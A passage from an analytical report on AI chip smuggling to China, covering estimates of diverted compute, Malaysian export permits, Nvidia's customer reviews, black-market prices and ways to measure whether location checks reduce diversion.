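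The formula also applies only if officials catch the smuggler before the sale. If they find out afterward, the smuggler has already earned the markup and risks only the penalty, so smuggling stops being profitable when p exceeds m / f. With a 50 percent markup and a penalty equal to the goods' value, that threshold is 50 percent instead of 20. At the June 2026 markup it is 100 percent, so even certain detection would only wipe out the profit. The speed of detection therefore matters, and a chip that stops responding to a landmark can raise an alarm within days, while the indictment in Lui's case came about 30 months after the alleged delivery.

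Nobody has measured a smuggler's chance of being caught. Epoch AI assumes about 25 percent of smuggled computing power eventually comes to light, with a 90 percent range of 10 to 80 percent, although a note in its study gives 60 percent as the upper end. Epoch based this assumption on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. If it is right, the risk in mid-2025 was slightly above the 20 percent that would deter a smuggler who expected to lose the goods if caught, but well below the 50 percent needed if detection came after the sale.

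Companies that sell to smugglers can lose money even if prosecutors don't charge them. Super Micro's shares lost a third of their value the day after prosecutors announced the charges against Liaw, according to Jacobs in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*. The risk of such a loss gives server makers a good reason to check their customers, whether or not it deters smugglers.

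### How many chips smugglers have moved

To tell whether diversion has fallen, researchers first need to know how much there was. The two main estimates measure different things:

| | CNAS | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2024 | 2024 and 2025 |
| Median | about 140,000 chips | computing power of 660,000 H100s |
| Range | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Share of China's computing power | 10% of the training capacity acquired in 2024 | about a third of the total |

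CNAS simulated two routes based on cases reported in the news. In one, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers. In the other, real cloud companies buy large quantities, keep some of the chips and send the rest to China. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable.

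Epoch AI made two estimates of the number of smuggled chips and combined them. For the first, it listed alleged diversions and adjusted the total for false allegations and undiscovered smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000 H100 equivalents. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells, and got 700,000. The estimates are similar but not fully independent, because both rely on news reports and may include some of the same chips.

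The estimate based on diversions depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. Suppose the known cases brought 150,000 H100 equivalents to China. The total would be 600,000 if those cases represent 25 percent of all smuggling, and 1.5 million if they represent 10 percent.

Two companies, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100 equivalents on Epoch AI's list. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia counted roughly 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and the Megaspeed figure comes from that difference. The rest may not have gone to China, so Epoch AI allows for the possibility that Megaspeed smuggled none.

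Epoch AI's estimate that 660,000 H100 equivalents make up one-third of China's computing power implies a total of about 2 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates a higher total of 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, because it also counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The 660,000 would be 24 percent of that total.

Later reports also suggest that many chips were diverted. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* describes an investigation by The Information into a network that allegedly moved around 240,000 chips into China. Reuters couldn't verify the allegation. Adding the 240,000 to Epoch AI's estimate would probably count some chips twice, since the alleged network includes Megaspeed.

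Trade records provide a check that doesn't depend on news reports. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion gap would buy about 91,000 H100s at $280,000 per eight-chip server. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, although not every server contains AI chips and the two countries may record the same shipment differently.

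Epoch AI estimates that smuggled computing power tripled from 159,000 H100 equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because smugglers switched to faster chips. The number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds. The estimates don't cover 2026, when prosecutors brought most of the large cases and Nvidia tightened its checks. Epoch AI assumed how each year's total was split among quarters, so the quarterly figures can't show whether a new rule worked.

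### Malaysia's export permits

Malaysia has required permits to export American AI chips since July 2025, which gives researchers a clear date for comparing smuggling before and after. Malaysian GPU imports rose from $1.12 billion in January 2025 to $2.74 billion in April, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*. But a fall in imports after July wouldn't prove that the permits worked, because imports might have fallen anyway. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* notes that buyers were also hurrying to get hardware before the AI Diffusion Rule took effect.

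The permits have helped officials catch some shipments. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 72 servers in June 2026 and another 30 in October. They suspect the same syndicate of five smuggling attempts. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* values the seizures at more than $25 million in total. That is less than 1 percent of the $3.2 billion gap in the trade records, though the gap is from earlier years.

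Other equipment still reached China. In November 2026 the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had originally delivered a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in Shanghai to a buyer in Malaysia. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Gigabyte shipped the rack in late 2025, after the permits began, and that the buyer had signed an agreement not to resell it to restricted destinations. The agreement evidently didn't keep the rack out of China, but Gigabyte traced the buyer through the serial numbers and so knew which customer to question.

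The Rakyat Post also says Malaysia admits that it lacks specific laws against re-exporting chips, which is hard to reconcile with the permit requirement that customs officers are enforcing. The seizures and the rack show that smuggling through Malaysia continued after the permits were introduced. It is unclear whether smuggling fell, because nobody has published comparable figures for the months before and after.

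The permits may also have encouraged remote rental. They left Chinese data centers some room to import American chips for use inside Malaysia, according to The Star's *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access*. The Korea Times cites an estimate that Chinese technology companies lease about 65 percent of the data center capacity in Johor, the state next to Singapore. But Chinese companies were expanding there well before July 2025, so the permits can't explain all of that leasing.

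### Nvidia's shorter customer list

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had cut the number of Asian customers allowed to buy its AI chips by more than half. Nair, in *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown, FT reports*, writes that Nvidia's staff had visited data centers, verified contracts and interviewed users in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. Over half of the previous customers failed the first review, most notably specialized cloud companies. Those that failed can reapply after making changes. The Financial Times relied on three unnamed people, and Reuters couldn't immediately verify its report.

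If the report is accurate, the checks closed many accounts that smugglers could have used. The half of Nvidia's customers that failed were not necessarily all smuggling, since a small company might have failed because it couldn't document its own customers. The number of customers removed is also a poor guide to the number of chips they bought. If Nvidia removed 60 companies that bought 5 percent of its chips, smugglers may have lost much less than the headline suggests.

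Some of the removed companies may also be buying through a distributor or an approved company that orders for them, and they still have the chips they bought earlier. To find out whether the list reduced diversion, Nvidia would have to compare orders before and after the review and look for approved companies that suddenly began buying much more.

Nvidia went further in November and told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a report summarized in AFP's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026). A complete halt makes it much harder to divert new servers through these countries, but it also stops honest buyers. And it makes it hard to isolate the effect of the customer list, because any fall in diversion after November could come from the halt.

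### Prosecutions and rising prices

Prices in China are the best evidence that enforcement has reduced the supply of smuggled chips. Four industry sources told Reuters that prices for B300 servers rose sharply after the March 2026 charges in the Super Micro case. Buyers have also had to wait longer for deliveries, according to Dagens PS's *Förbjudna Nvidia-chip säljs dyrt på svarta marknaden*. The Chinese price nearly doubled while the US price rose by only 10 percent, so worldwide demand can't explain the whole increase in China.

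Demand inside China was also rising quickly. The Standard reports that use of three Chinese AI developers' models grew as much as six- or sevenfold between December and February or March. Chinese companies were waiting for H200s that both governments had approved but Nvidia hadn't yet shipped. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that a customs freeze also contributed to the shortage, and that five-year-old A100 servers tripled in price to as much as $82,000.

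Rental prices inside China suggest that computing power has become scarcer there over a longer period. In 2024, Chinese data centers charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, less than American ones did, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. By June 2026, renting in China often cost at least as much as in the United States. Lower supply, higher demand or both could also explain this change.

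None of these reports gives the number of servers dealers sold. If a dealer used to sell ten a month at $1 million each and now sells four at $3 million, fewer chips reach China, but the dealer's monthly revenue has grown from $10 million to $12 million. If the dealer still sells ten, the same number of chips reach China at a higher price. One Shenzhen seller quoted by The Insider expects demand to become very low once prices pass a certain point, which would hurt the business. High prices would then reduce smuggling even if no smuggler feared being caught.

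Prosecutions can also reduce supply without deterring anyone. The alleged Super Micro scheme accounts for half of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of known cases, so ending it would have removed a large supplier. But the higher prices that followed made smuggling more attractive to others. If the penalty equaled the value of the goods, a smuggler selling at November prices could expect to profit even with a 70 percent chance of being caught before the sale.

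### Moving to another country or renting

Smugglers and their customers have already changed routes in response to enforcement. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* describes a Chinese company that trained a model in a Malaysian data center under a contract signed by its Singapore subsidiary. When Singapore tightened its controls, the data center asked the customer to register a Malaysian company instead. Employees then carried the training data to Malaysia on hard drives. The tighter controls complicated the arrangement, but the training still took place in Malaysia.

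Officials would have to look at the whole region to detect such changes. If suspicious shipments through Malaysia fall by 1,000 servers and those through India rise by 800, diversion has fallen by only 200. There is no good evidence yet of a large move to India. C4ADS found some shipments through the country, but Outlook India reports that the government hasn't confirmed any smuggling operation comparable to those in Southeast Asia.

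Buyers can also rent servers instead of buying smuggled ones. Reuters found that companies that could no longer afford a B300 server were looking into renting one for up to 190,000 yuan a month. At that rate, about three years of rent would equal the 7 million yuan that a server cost in April. If the rented server is in China, renting only divides the smuggled supply among users. If it is in Malaysia or Thailand, fewer chips cross the Chinese border, but Chinese companies may have as much computing power as before.

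The November 2026 rule on remote access was meant to close that option for large customers. The Straits Times reported in early December that the new restrictions had largely cut Chinese AI laboratories off from newer chips. That conclusion may be premature, because the rule's transition period hasn't ended and a customer can still divide its rentals among several operators.

### Legal sales and Chinese chips

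Buyers have less reason to pay smugglers if they can get good chips legally. In April 2025, the United States restricted exports of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier controls. Demand for smuggled B200s soared, and the Financial Times estimated that at least $1 billion worth of banned chips reached China in about three months. The black market slowed when Nvidia announced that H20 licenses would soon resume, although no registry or location check had changed.

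Legal chip sales could reduce smuggling even if checks don't improve, which would make verification look more successful than it is. By December 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of about 880,000 less advanced chips to Chinese buyers, including H200s and AMD's MI325X. If all of them were H200s, they would provide more computing power than all the chips smuggled through 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. But some approved chips may not be delivered, and many buyers want the faster B300, so legal sales could reduce smuggling by less than these figures suggest.

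Chinese chips could reduce demand in the same way, but there are still too few of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* reports that large Chinese technology companies were rushing to buy Huawei chips in April, after a new model suggested that the chips could perform well. Beijing also discourages companies from buying American chips, although Tom's Hardware reports that it made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent in 2026.

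### Do the controls delay China?

Even if verification reduces smuggling, the export controls may not achieve their purpose, though supporters argue that they have kept China well behind. According to Epoch AI, about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, compared with 72 percent in the United States. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China had been trained on Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that very large training runs are difficult because Chinese chips often have defects and many developers share the supply.

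Critics reply that the controls give Chinese companies a reason to replace American technology. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that sales to China would keep the country dependent on American chips, while bans force Chinese chipmakers to improve. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from about 90 percent before the controls to 55 percent by spring 2026. Huawei said in September that its next AI chip would be ready three quarters earlier than planned.

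Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues instead that developers such as DeepSeek have responded to the shortage by making their models more efficient, so restricting hardware matters less than it used to. Chatham House concedes that the controls do limit Chinese companies' computing power. A developer with more efficient methods could also still use additional chips to train an even better model.

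How quickly China can replace Nvidia depends largely on whether its chipmakers lack customers or production capacity. Stopping chip smuggling would help them grow if they lack customers, but would mostly raise their prices, at least for a few years, if they already sell everything they can make. Epoch AI's research suggests that they lack capacity, because US controls also restrict the manufacturing equipment and memory that Huawei needs. The profits from higher prices could still pay for research and new factories, so the controls could delay China now but help its chip industry later.

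### Measuring the effect of registries and location checks

No published study isolates the effect of a registry or of location checks on smuggling. CNAS recommends a notification requirement and location checks but doesn't estimate how much either would reduce diversion. Researchers have had little to study because no government runs a full registry and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence was optional until recently. Nvidia announced the broader requirement less than two weeks after the remote access rule took effect and days after the reported halt in shipments to Southeast Asia, so a before-and-after comparison couldn't separate the effects of the three.

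Nvidia could learn more about whether location checks deter diversion by introducing the requirement in stages. It could enroll a randomly chosen half of its foreign cloud customers first and the other half six months later. Investigators could then buy or inspect servers in China, read the serial numbers and trace them to the original buyers, as Gigabyte did. If they traced 10 of the servers sold during those six months to the first group and 40 to the second, the checks would appear to have greatly reduced diversion.

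But smugglers might have bought more through the second group. If the two groups had leaked 25 servers each before the requirement, the total would still be 50, and the checks would have moved diversion without reducing it. Investigators would therefore have to search equally hard before and after the requirement began, and include buyers outside both groups.
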